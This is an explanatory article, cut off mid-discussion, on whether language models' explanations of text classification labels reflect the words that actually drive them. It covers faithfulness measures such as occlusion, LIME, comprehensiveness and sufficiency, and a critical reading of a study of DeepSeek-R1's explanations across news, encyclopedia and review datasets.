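# Do language models' stated reasons for a classification match the words that drive it?

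## What would count as a match between a stated reason and the words behind a label?

Text classification means assigning a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. A film review might be labelled Positive or Negative, and a news item World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Until recently, most people who needed a classifier trained one on texts that were already labelled. A large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given, can classify texts from a written instruction. It can also give a reason for its label in plain words, which few older classifiers could do.

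The reason a model states for its label is its *explanation* (many papers say *rationale*). A reader who sees "Positive, because the acting is superb" will normally assume that the word "superb" influenced the label, and may be right. Researchers have checked explanations against several different things, and an explanation can pass one check and fail another, so their results are hard to interpret without first defining a match.

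### What the model returns, and in which order

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an exchange in which a user asks ChatGPT whether a review of a "Lord of the Rings" film is positive or negative. ChatGPT answers that the review appears positive and that the phrases "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth" suggest admiration. "Gorgeously elaborate" is plainly praise, but "Middle-earth" is a place name, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it affected the label.

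A *free-text explanation* consists of the model's own sentences, which may quote the input, paraphrase it or bring in something from outside it. An *extractive explanation* consists only of words or passages from the input, and an experimenter usually has to ask for one. A prompt in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) begins "List all and only the most important words" and specifies a machine-readable format. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for about one word in five, and for one short film review it returned "rhythms, experience, watch". In another version of the prompt, they asked for a number between −1 and 1 for every word and punctuation mark.

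Extractive explanations are easier to test than free-text ones because an experimenter can delete exactly the listed words from the text and run the model again. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that this can't be done with a free-text explanation. Researchers instead have to search the explanation for particular words, or insert a new word into the input and see whether the explanation mentions it.

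The label and the explanation can come in either order. Write x for the text, ŷ for the label and z for the explanation, and let "~" mean "drawn from the probabilities the model assigns". Sun gives the label-first order as

ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ)

and the explanation-first order as

z ~ p(z | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, z).

A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it. An explanation written after the label therefore cannot have influenced it. When the explanation comes first, the label depends on both the text being classified and the explanation. This order doesn't guarantee a match, because the model may still write a sensible explanation and then choose a label for other reasons.

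Asking for an explanation also changes the classifier. Huang and colleagues ran ChatGPT on 100 sentences from a standard collection of film reviews. It labelled 92% of them correctly when it returned no explanation, 88% when it gave the label and then scored every word, and 85% when it scored the words first. When it had to list only a few words, accuracy fell to 83% with the label first and 80% with the words first. On 100 sentences a gap of three points is three sentences, so the ranking of the two orders is not secure, though a fall from 92 to 80 is harder to put down to luck. It may seem odd that an explanation which comes after the label can lower accuracy at all. The likely reason is that the request for it stands in the prompt from the start. Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT under two different prompts is in effect two different models, and that a test of an explanation should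 rerun the model under the prompt that produced it. (For the short word lists they could not keep to this rule themselves, and treated the lists as if an outside observer had supplied them.)

### Plausibility and faithfulness

There is no strong reason to expect a match by default. In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its label and has no access to information about how the label came about. If they are right, the explanation is just more generated text, which may or may not describe how the model produced the label.

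The vocabulary for this problem draws heavily on *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes it is the basis of the prediction.

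They also describe an imaginary tool that highlights random content words in a text when the label is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this tool would make better decisions, because the explanations look more sensible when the label is correct, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its label. A study that compares explanations of right and wrong labels can therefore find a real and useful difference without showing that the explanations are faithful.

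Jacovi and Goldberg give two rules for measuring faithfulness. People should not grade it, because a person who could see how the model reached its label would not need the explanation. Nor should it be measured against human-provided correct answers, because these reflect what the model *should* have done rather than what it did. For example, if a model labels a favourable review Negative because of the word "dull" and cites "dull" as its reason, the explanation is faithful even though the label is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly treats plausibility as an explanation's ability to convince people of the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

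An explanation probably can't be strictly faithful, because it is much shorter than the computation it describes and has to leave things out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want a graded measure of how faithful explanations are for a given model, task and set of inputs. Sun adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every existing measure is a proxy with its own assumptions.

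### What "the words that drive the label" can mean

"The words behind a label" can mean at least three things. They can be the words that predict the label in the data, such as "superb" if the reviews containing it are mostly positive. They can be the words that affect this particular model's output, so that removing them would change its label or its confidence. Or they can be the words that people would underline to justify the label. Only a match with the words that affect the model's output bears directly on faithfulness. A match with the words people would underline is evidence of plausibility. A match with the words that predict the label in the data is separate from both, since it concerns the task rather than the model or the reader.

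These often all coincide, so the distinction is easy to miss. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a case where they differ. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts outside its training data. When they examined one of its decisions, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the Atheism class. The word therefore predicted the label in the data and influenced the model's decision, but no reader would have underlined it. An explanation that quoted a remark about God would have looked far better than one that quoted "Posting", but it would have been less faithful to how the model made that decision.

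Words that predict the label in the data may also have no effect on a language model's label. The model did not necessarily learn from those data, and it can use word order, irony or prior information about the film. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models may still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed from the text. In that case, "superb" may be an excellent predictor in the data and the word a reader would underline, even though the model's label for this text does not depend on it.

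The measures are easiest to follow on a single text. Take this invented review:

> The plot is dull, but the acting is superb and the ending moving.

Suppose the model labels it Positive and lists "superb" and "moving" as the words that mattered. An annotator, asked to mark the words that justify the correct label, marks "acting is superb" and "ending moving". All the figures in the table are also invented.

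| Word | Contribution to Positive in a simple linear classifier | Model's probability of Positive with only this word deleted | Marked by the annotator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +0.9 | 0.70 | yes |
| moving | +0.5 | 0.72 | yes |
| acting | 0 | 0.79 | yes |
| ending | 0 | 0.80 | yes |
| dull | −0.8 | 0.93 | no |
| plot | −0.2 | 0.80 | no |

The model assigns Positive a probability of 0.80 on the full text, 0.30 without "superb" and "moving", and 0.90 on those two words alone.

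### Measuring which words predict the label in the data

To find predictive words, researchers can train a *reference classifier*: a simple linear model that learns the same task from labelled texts, and whose word weights anyone can read off. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, does this in order to compare a language model's explanations of right and wrong labels. For a text x and a class c, the contribution of a word f is

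contribution = TF-IDF(f, x) × β(c, f).

TF-IDF stands for "term frequency times inverse document frequency", and it measures how prominent a word is in this text given how common it is elsewhere. In its plainest form it is

TF-IDF(f, x) = (number of times f occurs in x) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n the number that contain f. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word found in all of them gets log(1) = 0, however often it occurs. A word found in only 20 gets log(50), about 3.9 with natural logarithms, for each occurrence. Software usually smooths this formula and rescales the values so that long and short texts are comparable. A word that is absent from the text gets zero and so contributes nothing.

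The other factor, β, is the weight the linear classifier has learned for the word and the class. If "superb" appears mainly in positive reviews, it gets a weight above zero for Positive, and a word typical of negative reviews gets a weight below zero. TF-IDF is never negative here, so the weight alone determines the sign of a contribution, while both factors determine its size. If "superb" has a TF-IDF value of 0.45 in the invented review and a weight of 2.0, it contributes 0.9.

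The classifier adds up the contributions and a constant. If the constant and the remaining words are set to zero, the invented review scores 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.4. Logistic regression, the most common classifier of this kind, converts that score into a probability of about 0.60 for Positive. The language model's probability was 0.80. The difference is not an error, because these are two different classifiers that happen to agree on the label. A word's contribution in one does not measure its influence in the other. Patil says so explicitly, and describes the method as a comparison with outside lexical evidence rather than a test of faithfulness.

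A *cue* is a word or two-word phrase in the input that is evidence for or against a label. A *supporting cue* raises the score for a stated reference label, and a *contradicting cue* lowers it. If the reference label is Positive, "superb" and "moving" are supporting cues, and "dull" and "plot" are contradicting cues. If it is Negative, the roles are reversed. "Plot" lowers the Positive score because reviewers in this imagined collection who mention the plot tend to complain about it, even though the word itself is neutral and no reader would mark it as a criticism.

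*Coverage* is the share of a given set of cues that appears in the explanation. The model's list of "superb" and "moving" includes both supporting cues and neither contradicting cue, so its coverage is 1 for support and 0 for contradiction. If the model had instead written "The plot is dull, but superb acting and a moving ending outweigh it", coverage would be 1 for both. If it had written "The reviewer admires the performances and was touched by the close", coverage would be 0 for both, although that sentence gives the same reasons as the list. Patil's matching allows for differences in capitalization, punctuation and inflection, but not for paraphrase. Low coverage in a free-text explanation can therefore mean that the model cited other evidence, or only that it described the same evidence in other words.

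### Measuring which words move the model

The most direct way to find out whether a word matters to a model is to take it out and look. *Occlusion* does this one word at a time. Huang and colleagues write it as

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w),

where f is the model's score for the label. For "superb" in the invented review the value is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and for "moving" it is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. For "dull" it is 0.80 − 0.93 = −0.13: the model becomes surer of Positive once the criticism has gone.

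With an open model, the score f can be the probability the model assigns to the label. Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so they asked it to write down a confidence between 0 and 1 and used that number. Deleting one word often left the number unchanged, which reflects the limits of this measure as much as the influence of the word.

Single deletions also understate the influence of words that can substitute for each other. In the invented review, deleting "superb" alone lowers the probability by 0.10 and deleting "moving" alone lowers it by 0.08, but deleting both lowers it by 0.50, far more than the sum of 0.18. An occlusion table would make each word look almost unnecessary because the other can still support the label.

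*LIME* (short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, deals with part of this problem by deleting many words at once, in many combinations. It starts from the text and makes variants by keeping a random subset of its words. It runs the model on each variant, gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. Formally, it looks for a function g, a weighted sum over the words present, that makes

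Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, where z runs over the variants and π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original text. A limit on the number of words with non-zero weights keeps the result short enough to read. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the method and its many descendants, describes the same steps, with the option of masking or replacing a word where the original dropped it.

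LIME and the reference classifier both produce a list of words with positive and negative weights. The reference classifier fits the labels of thousands of texts, whereas LIME fits one model's behaviour on variants of one text. LIME also takes a lot of computation. Its standard software makes 5,000 variants per text by default. Huang and colleagues cut this to an average of 183, and one explanation still took about twenty minutes. Because the fitted model is linear, it can fit poorly when a decision depends on how words combine. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting how good the fit is. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this whole family of methods to the assumption, which they do not endorse, that different parts of the input contribute independently. The word "but" in the invented review is a counterexample, because it expresses no opinion yet tells a reader to give more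 weight to what follows.

Occlusion and LIME produce word scores with which one can compare the model's explanation. It is also possible to test the explanation itself, by deleting the words it cites. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets with human-marked evidence, set out the two standard measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the cited words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the cited words)

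High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence falls when the cited words are removed. Low sufficiency is also good, because sufficiency measures the confidence lost when only the cited words are kept, and a small loss means those words were nearly enough by themselves. For the invented review, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The probability also falls below 0.5, so the label flips to Negative, and some studies count only such flips. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. The negative value means the model is more confident with the two cited words alone than with the whole review, which is unsurprising because "dull" has been removed.

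On both measures, "superb" and "moving" explain this imaginary model's label well. But deleting any words will often lower a model's confidence, so DeYoung and colleagues also report scores for words chosen at random. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for words ranked by LIME and 0.058 for random words. If the model had listed "dull" alongside "superb" and "moving", the experimenter would have deleted evidence against the label along with the evidence for it. That would probably have lowered the comprehensiveness score, making the explanation look less faithful because it included counterevidence.

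### Measuring agreement with the words people mark

When an annotator has marked the evidence for a label, an explanation can be scored by counting the words it shares with the annotation. *Precision* is the share of the cited words that the annotator also marked. *Recall* is the share of the marked words that the explanation cites. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are. In the invented review, the annotator marked five words ("acting", "is", "superb", "ending", "moving"), and the model cited two of them and no others. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/5 = 0.4, and F1 is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57.

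The model picked out the same two judgements as the annotator, so we learn little about it from that middling score. It lost marks because the annotator underlined phrases and the model listed single words. DeYoung and colleagues also use a version that compares whole passages and counts a match only if the two passages share more than half of the words they cover between them. By that rule "superb" fails against "acting is superb" (one word in three) and "moving" just fails against "ending moving" (exactly half), so F1 drops to zero. The same explanation would have scored perfectly on both versions against a second annotator who had marked only the two adjectives.

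Annotators do differ in this way. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority and found an average F1 of 0.80 for film reviews and 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. An explanation that scores below 1 may therefore be as close to the marked evidence as another person's would be. Incomplete marking also distorts the scores. In some datasets, annotators marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so a model loses precision for citing good evidence they left unmarked, and recall only roughly measures how much of the evidence the model found. Herrewijnen and colleagues object more generally to using a single reference explanation in tasks such as hate-speech detection, where people with different backgrounds read the same post differently and may all have sound reasons.

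One ranking of words can also agree better with people than another does, yet be worse at identifying the words that influence the model. DeYoung and colleagues took one classifier of film reviews and ranked its words in several ways, including by LIME and by the model's attention weights, which govern how much each word's representation counts in the result. The attention ranking agreed better with the human marks, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a summary of precision and recall over all cut-off points. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, which measures influence on the model, with 0.187 against 0.129. A dataset of commonsense questions gave the same pattern. On two others, a fact-checking task and one about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME did better on both measures, so there is no general trade-off. These models were small by present standards, and the rankings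 came from outside methods rather than from anything the models wrote. Still, the results show that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish faithfulness.

### What deletion does to a text

Occlusion, LIME, comprehensiveness and sufficiency all remove words, which can leave text that no reviewer would write. Without "superb" and "moving", the invented review reads "The plot is dull, but the acting is and the ending". With only those words, it reads "superb moving". A model may treat broken text differently from ordinary text for reasons that have little to do with the missing words, so the drop from 0.80 to 0.30 could reflect the lost praise, the damaged grammar, or both.

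Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured how the method of removing words affects the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers would train further for each task. They removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways, such as cutting them out, replacing them with a special mask symbol, or hiding them from the model's attention mechanism. The choice of method changed accuracy by as much as 10 points on one sentiment task, so accuracy depended on more than the information lost. Cutting the words out, as most tests on language models do, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them did.

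They then trained further models on a mix of ordinary texts and texts with most words missing, so that broken text would be familiar. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the deletion scores changed far more. On the yes/no questions, deleting the best set of words found by random search lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 56 points, compared with 32 for the model trained on the mix. Hase and colleagues explain that deletions that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the resulting text is unfamiliar to the model. A high comprehensiveness score can thus come partly from the model's unfamiliarity with damaged text, which depends on incidental details of its training that nobody expects an explanation to include.

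It is uncertain how far this applies to today's large language models. Their training data includes many fragments, lists and garbled sentences, so they may handle a missing adjective well. But Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify reviews with words removed, and they had to add an instruction to do its best even if the sentence made no sense. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same input can yield different labels on different runs, and that even removing a comma can change the output, so a single changed label after a deletion is weak evidence that the deleted word drove the original label.

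*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes one gentler version of the test, which blanks out a random part of each word's numerical representation, in proportion to the word's importance, and leaves the word order intact. It requires access to the inside of the model, which users of commercial systems do not have. Most tests of what language models cite therefore still delete whole words, and their results are hard to interpret when the label doesn't change. Herrewijnen and colleagues regard deletion as unsuitable for language models because a model may answer from its training and ignore the text. But they also accept that an explanation attributing the label to "superb" is not faithful if the label stays the same without that word. That conclusion seems too strong for a single word. Both "superb" and "moving" mattered in the invented review, but deleting "superb" doesn't change the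 label because "moving" is still there.

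## Do explanations cite the words that predict the label in the data?

Without altering the text, researchers can check whether an explanation mentions the predictive words, or cues, identified by a reference classifier. Patil did this for about 100,000 texts. Explanations of correct labels cited more supporting cues and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of wrong labels did, a pattern Patil calls the *support-contra asymmetry*. The direction of the difference seems reliable on three of the four datasets Patil has tried, but its size is much less certain. Even explanations of correct labels omit a large share of the strongest cues.

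### The texts and the reference classifiers

All the explanations come from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Patil had it classify texts from three datasets. IMDB contains film reviews, labelled Positive or Negative. AG News contains short news items, labelled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. WikiOntology contains encyclopedia entries, labelled by the kind of thing they describe, such as a company or a building.

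| Dataset | Texts | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy | Wrong labels this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 96.5% | about 875 |
| AG News | 7,458 | 84.7% | about 1,140 |
| WikiOntology | 70,000 | 96.9% | about 2,170 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It matters because the size of the smaller group limits how precisely right and wrong labels can be compared, and the wrong labels are always the smaller group here.

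Patil's two topic datasets look like standard ones, with small differences. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) introduced an AG News test set of 7,600 items, 142 more than Patil used, and a test set of exactly 70,000 entries from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The DBpedia set has 14 classes, whereas Patil counts 15 for WikiOntology. Patil may have dropped items for which the model returned no usable answer from AG News and given such items their own class in WikiOntology, which would explain both differences, but this is a guess.

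For each dataset, Patil trained two linear reference classifiers, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), on the same TF-IDF values. Training a logistic regression sets the weights to make the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible, while training an SVM sets them to leave the widest margin between classes, so the texts nearest the boundary have the most influence. Patil then ranked the cues in each text by their contribution and kept the *k* strongest supporting and the *k* strongest contradicting ones, with *k* set to 3, 5 or 7.

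These classifiers are simple but good at assigning topic labels. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, a logistic regression on phrases of up to five words mislabelled 7.64% of AG News items and 1.31% of DBpedia entries. DeepSeek-R1 mislabelled 15.3% and 3.1% in Patil's study. The linear classifier was trained on 120,000 labelled news items and 560,000 labelled DBpedia entries, so it could learn each dataset's boundaries between labels, such as Business and Sci/Tech in AG News. A language model that works from an instruction has to infer them.

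If Patil's own classifiers did about as well, they would have mislabelled roughly 570 of the 7,458 news items, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 1,140. At least half of DeepSeek-R1's errors would then be on items where the words together predicted the dataset's label. An explanation could have cited those words as evidence for the right answer.

### From matched words to an asymmetry

For each text, Patil calculates coverage, the share of cues in a set that appear in the explanation, once for the strongest supporting cues and once for the strongest contradicting ones. Exact matching counts a cue as appearing only if the explanation contains the same string of characters. Lemma matching compares dictionary forms, so "moved" in an explanation would match "moving" in the review.

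The invented review from earlier ("The plot is dull, but the acting is superb and the ending moving") has only two cues of each kind, so all three values of *k* select the same ones: "superb" and "moving" support Positive, and "dull" and "plot" contradict it. Suppose the model labels the review Positive and writes, "The superb acting outweighs a dull plot." Coverage is 1/2 for support and 2/2 for contradiction. The label is correct and the explanation is sensible, but the contradiction score is the highest possible because coverage counts any mention of a cue, even one made in order to dismiss it.

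Patil averages these values over all correct labels and over all wrong ones, and then takes two differences:

Δ(support) = mean support coverage for correct labels − mean support coverage for wrong labels

Δ(contradiction) = mean contradiction coverage for correct labels − mean contradiction coverage for wrong labels

The asymmetry is the first minus the second:

asymmetry = Δ(support) − Δ(contradiction).

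Suppose the model labels the invented review Positive on one run, citing "superb" and "moving", and Negative on another, citing "dull" and "plot". If the reference label is Positive, the correct run scores 1 for support and 0 for contradiction, and the wrong run scores 0 and 1. Support minus contradiction is 1 for the correct run and −1 for the wrong run, so the asymmetry is 2, the maximum. An asymmetry of zero means the balance between supporting and contradicting cues is the same for right and wrong labels.

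The asymmetry is more informative than either difference alone because it depends less on the length of the explanation. Longer explanations mention more words of every kind. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer explanations for its wrong labels, contradiction coverage would rise for that reason alone, but support coverage would rise too, and subtracting one from the other would cancel much of the effect.

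The meaning of the asymmetry depends heavily on which label the cues are compared with, and the definition is ambiguous about this. Patil's abstract divides the cues into those for and against the *predicted* label, while the discussion describes contradicting cues as ones that oppose the *true* label. These labels differ when the prediction is wrong, and in a task with two labels, the supporting and contradicting cues then swap. In the example above, using Negative as the reference label for the second run would turn "dull" and "plot" into supporting cues and reduce the asymmetry from 2 to 0.

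### How many of the strongest cues appear

The table shows average coverage at five cues of each kind, with logistic regression as the reference classifier. The figures are from the first version of the study, which Patil posted in October 2025. A later revision changed the differences for IMDB but not those for WikiOntology.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1's label | Support, lemma | Support, exact | Contradiction, lemma | Contradiction, exact |
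|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | correct | 0.515 | 0.520 | 0.120 | 0.127 |
| WikiOntology | wrong | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.211 | 0.217 |
| AG News | correct | 0.534 | 0.533 | 0.154 | 0.157 |
| AG News | wrong | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.247 | 0.252 |
| IMDB | correct | 0.227 | 0.368 | 0.156 | 0.176 |
| IMDB | wrong | 0.196 | 0.249 | 0.172 | 0.221 |

In numbers of words, when DeepSeek-R1 labels an encyclopedia entry correctly, its explanation mentions on average 2.6 of the five strongest supporting cues and 0.6 of the five strongest contradicting ones. When the label is wrong, it mentions 1.5 supporting cues and 1.1 contradicting ones. On AG News the change is smaller, with supporting cues falling from 2.7 to 2.4 and contradicting cues rising from 0.8 to 1.2. On IMDB, with lemma matching, explanations of wrong labels mention on average about a sixth of a supporting cue fewer and less than a tenth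 of a contradicting cue more, a difference too small to see in a single explanation.

For correct labels, explanations omit roughly half of the strongest supporting cues on the two news topic tasks and about seven in ten on IMDB film reviews (63% by exact matching, 77% by lemma). They therefore can't be relied on to list the most predictive words in the text.

Some of this shortfall comes from the measure, which doesn't count paraphrases. In the first version, Patil also tried a looser rule based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. It raised support coverage for correct labels from 0.52 to 0.61 on WikiOntology and from 0.53 to 0.58 on AG News, which still leaves around four cues in ten unmentioned. Patil took the increase as a sign that the explanations paraphrase the cues. That seems generous, because edit distance measures similarity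 in spelling and so rates "cast" as closer to "last" than "film" is to "movie".

Explanations can also leave out predictive words for good reason. A review several paragraphs long can contain a dozen words of praise, any two of which would justify the label. Patil similarly says that sentiment is spread over many expressions, while a few distinctive terms often identify a topic. Some predictive words are poor reasons for a label. In the newsgroup example from Ribeiro and colleagues, "Posting" predicted the Atheism label extremely well, but a model would lose coverage for leaving it out of its explanation.

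Still, DeepSeek-R1's explanations are selective. When the label is correct, they mention supporting cues four times as often as contradicting ones on WikiOntology and more than three times as often on AG News. When the label is wrong, the ratio is smaller, but they still mention more supporting cues than contradicting ones on all three datasets. Patil writes in the abstract that explanations of wrong labels "reference substantially more contradicting evidence", which means more than explanations of correct labels do, not more contradicting than supporting evidence.

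The exact-match figures for IMDB may be too high. Lemma matching should find nearly everything that exact matching finds, plus inflected forms, yet for correct labels it gives only 0.227, compared with 0.368 for exact matching. One possible cause is that the exact search also counts a cue when it occurs inside a longer word, as "act" does in "character". If so, explanations of correct labels on IMDB omit about eight in ten cues rather than six.

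### The size of the asymmetry

Patil estimated the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the texts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance in the selection of texts is unlikely to explain the difference. All values below are for five cues.

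| Dataset | Version and reference classifier | Asymmetry, lemma | Asymmetry, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | both versions, logistic regression | 0.304 (0.201 to 0.409) | 0.308 (0.203 to 0.414) |
| AG News | first, logistic regression | 0.154 (0.133 to 0.175) | 0.153 (0.132 to 0.174) |
| AG News | revised, SVM | 0.265 (0.243 to 0.287) | 0.260 (0.239 to 0.282) |
| IMDB | first, logistic regression | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.062) | 0.163 (0.145 to 0.180) |
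| IMDB | revised, logistic regression | 0.134 (0.115 to 0.152) | 0.166 (0.146 to 0.185) |
| GoEmotions | first only, logistic regression | 0.014 (−0.034 to 0.059) | 0.047 (−0.004 to 0.098) |

On the first three datasets, every interval lies above zero, whichever matching rule Patil used. The number of cues makes little difference to this result, though the asymmetry shrinks with more cues. In the revised figures with lemma matching, going from three cues to seven lowers it from 0.345 to 0.291 on WikiOntology, from 0.288 to 0.246 on AG News and from 0.168 to 0.111 on IMDB. This decline would be expected if the strongest cues separate right from wrong labels best and the weaker ones reduce the contrast.

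The choice of reference classifier matters more. On AG News, replacing logistic regression with the SVM raises the asymmetry from about 0.15 to about 0.26, with DeepSeek-R1 and the news items unchanged. Patil argues that the agreement between the two classifiers makes the finding more robust. This is true of the effect's direction, but the two classifiers give different sizes for the asymmetry. They would also probably agree on many cues anyway, because both are linear, use the same TF-IDF values and learn from the same labels.

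The choice between logistic regression and the SVM also affects a comparison between tasks. The revision contains a table meant to show that the result holds for different numbers of cues. Its WikiOntology and IMDB rows match the logistic regression results, but its AG News rows match the SVM results. Patil reports an AG News support difference of 0.12 to 0.13 under the SVM and 0.05 to 0.06 under logistic regression, and the table's AG News values range from 0.118 to 0.134. With the two methods mixed, AG News appears close behind WikiOntology and well ahead of IMDB.

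That ordering fits Patil's conclusion that the asymmetry is strongest for topics and more moderate for sentiment. When logistic regression is used for every dataset, most of the gap disappears. With lemma matching, AG News is at 0.154 and IMDB at 0.134. With exact matching, IMDB is slightly higher, at 0.166 against 0.153 for AG News. Only WikiOntology still differs clearly. The idea that sentiment is spread over more words explains why IMDB explanations mention fewer of the top cues, but there is little evidence that this spread also weakens the asymmetry.

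### The dataset that the revision leaves out

GoEmotions, the fourth dataset in the first version, requires much finer distinctions than the others, with labels including admiration, annoyance, gratitude and remorse. DeepSeek-R1 often defaulted to Neutral. The asymmetry was 0.014 with lemma matching (interval −0.034 to 0.059) and 0.047 with exact matching, and both intervals include zero. With exact matching, support coverage was 0.067 higher for correct labels (interval 0.028 to 0.106), but contradiction coverage was if anything slightly higher for correct labels too, the opposite of the pattern elsewhere.

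The first version nevertheless described a robust pattern across tasks and called the effect "weakest" on emotions. The revision drops GoEmotions and correctly reports that the pattern holds across all three remaining datasets.

There may be a sound reason for dropping the GoEmotions result from the revision. According to the first version, emotion labels were hard for both the logistic regression and the language model. If the reference classifier often gets the label wrong, its cue words are poor, and comparing explanations with them will show little whatever the explanations contain. In that case, the result shows that the method needs a competent linear classifier. Alternatively, explanations may not separate right from wrong labels in this way when the categories are subtle. The published figures can't settle which is true, but someone who reads only the revision wouldn't know the question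 exists. The asymmetry appeared on three of four datasets, all with fairly clear-cut labels.

The IMDB results also changed between the versions. With lemma matching, the asymmetry nearly tripled, from 0.047 to 0.134. With exact matching, it barely moved, from 0.163 to 0.166, but the support difference fell from 0.118 to 0.084 and the contradiction difference grew from −0.044 to −0.082. A correction to the lemma rule would explain the change under lemma matching but not the changes under exact matching, so Patil must have altered something else as well, perhaps the cues or the explanations. The two matching rules now produce similar results. Still, the shift between versions is much larger than the intervals would lead one to expect, because a bootstrap captures only the variation that comes from which texts are sampled.

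In the first version, the intervals are a safer guide than the column headed *p*, which is best ignored. A *p* value is normally the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference. The column lists values such as 0.992 for differences many times larger than their margin of error, where a normal *p* would be close to zero. It might instead give the share of bootstrap samples that had the expected sign, but that share should be practically 1 for the AG News support difference (0.062, with an interval of 0.047 to 0.077).

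### What counts as a wrong label

All these comparisons treat the dataset's label as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) independently checked IMDB's labels in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used an algorithm to flag 1,310 of the 25,000 test reviews as possibly mislabelled, and showed each flagged review to five people. For 725 reviews, or 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three of the five agreed with the dataset's label. A majority chose the opposite label for 173 of these, and no label had a majority for the other 552.

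DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the official IMDB labels on about 875 reviews. If it sided with the human majority on all 173 clear cases, about a fifth of its supposed errors were correct answers. With the official label as the reference, each of those cases would add to the asymmetry for a reason unrelated to bad explanations. For example, if a hostile review is officially labeled Positive and the model labels it Negative, citing the hostile words, the scoring records a wrong label and an explanation full of cues that contradict the official label.

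A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the first version, with exact matching, explanations of correct IMDB labels cover 0.192 more of the supporting cues than of the contradicting cues (0.368 − 0.176). For wrong labels the figure is 0.028 (0.249 − 0.221). Assume that a fifth of the wrong group consists of mislabelled reviews, and that their explanations resemble those of other correct answers with the cues reversed, so that each contributes −0.192. The genuine errors must then average

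(0.028 + 0.2 × 0.192) / 0.8 ≈ 0.083,

and the asymmetry falls from 0.163 to 0.192 − 0.083, or about 0.11. With lemma matching the same steps take it from 0.047 to about 0.02. These are close to worst cases for the 173 reviews, because DeepSeek-R1 need not have sided with the majority every time. On the other hand, the 552 disputed reviews could have a similar effect, and Northcutt and colleagues checked only the reviews that their algorithm had flagged. The asymmetry on IMDB probably survives, at a lower value than Patil reports.

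### How many errors lie behind the WikiOntology result

WikiOntology has the widest intervals of the three, even though it has the largest asymmetry and by far the most texts, which should make its intervals the narrowest. Its interval for the support difference runs from 0.143 to 0.280, about 0.07 either side of the middle. The AG News interval is 0.015 either side, with a tenth as many texts.

The expected width follows from a standard formula. For a difference between two averages, the interval extends on each side by about

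1.96 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of wrong and correct labels and s is the typical spread of coverage from one explanation to the next. On AG News, with 1,141 wrong labels and 6,317 correct ones, an interval of ±0.015 implies a spread of 0.24. The revised IMDB interval implies 0.21. Both are believable for a share that can only move in steps of a fifth, which suggests that Patil analysed all or nearly all of the errors on those two datasets.

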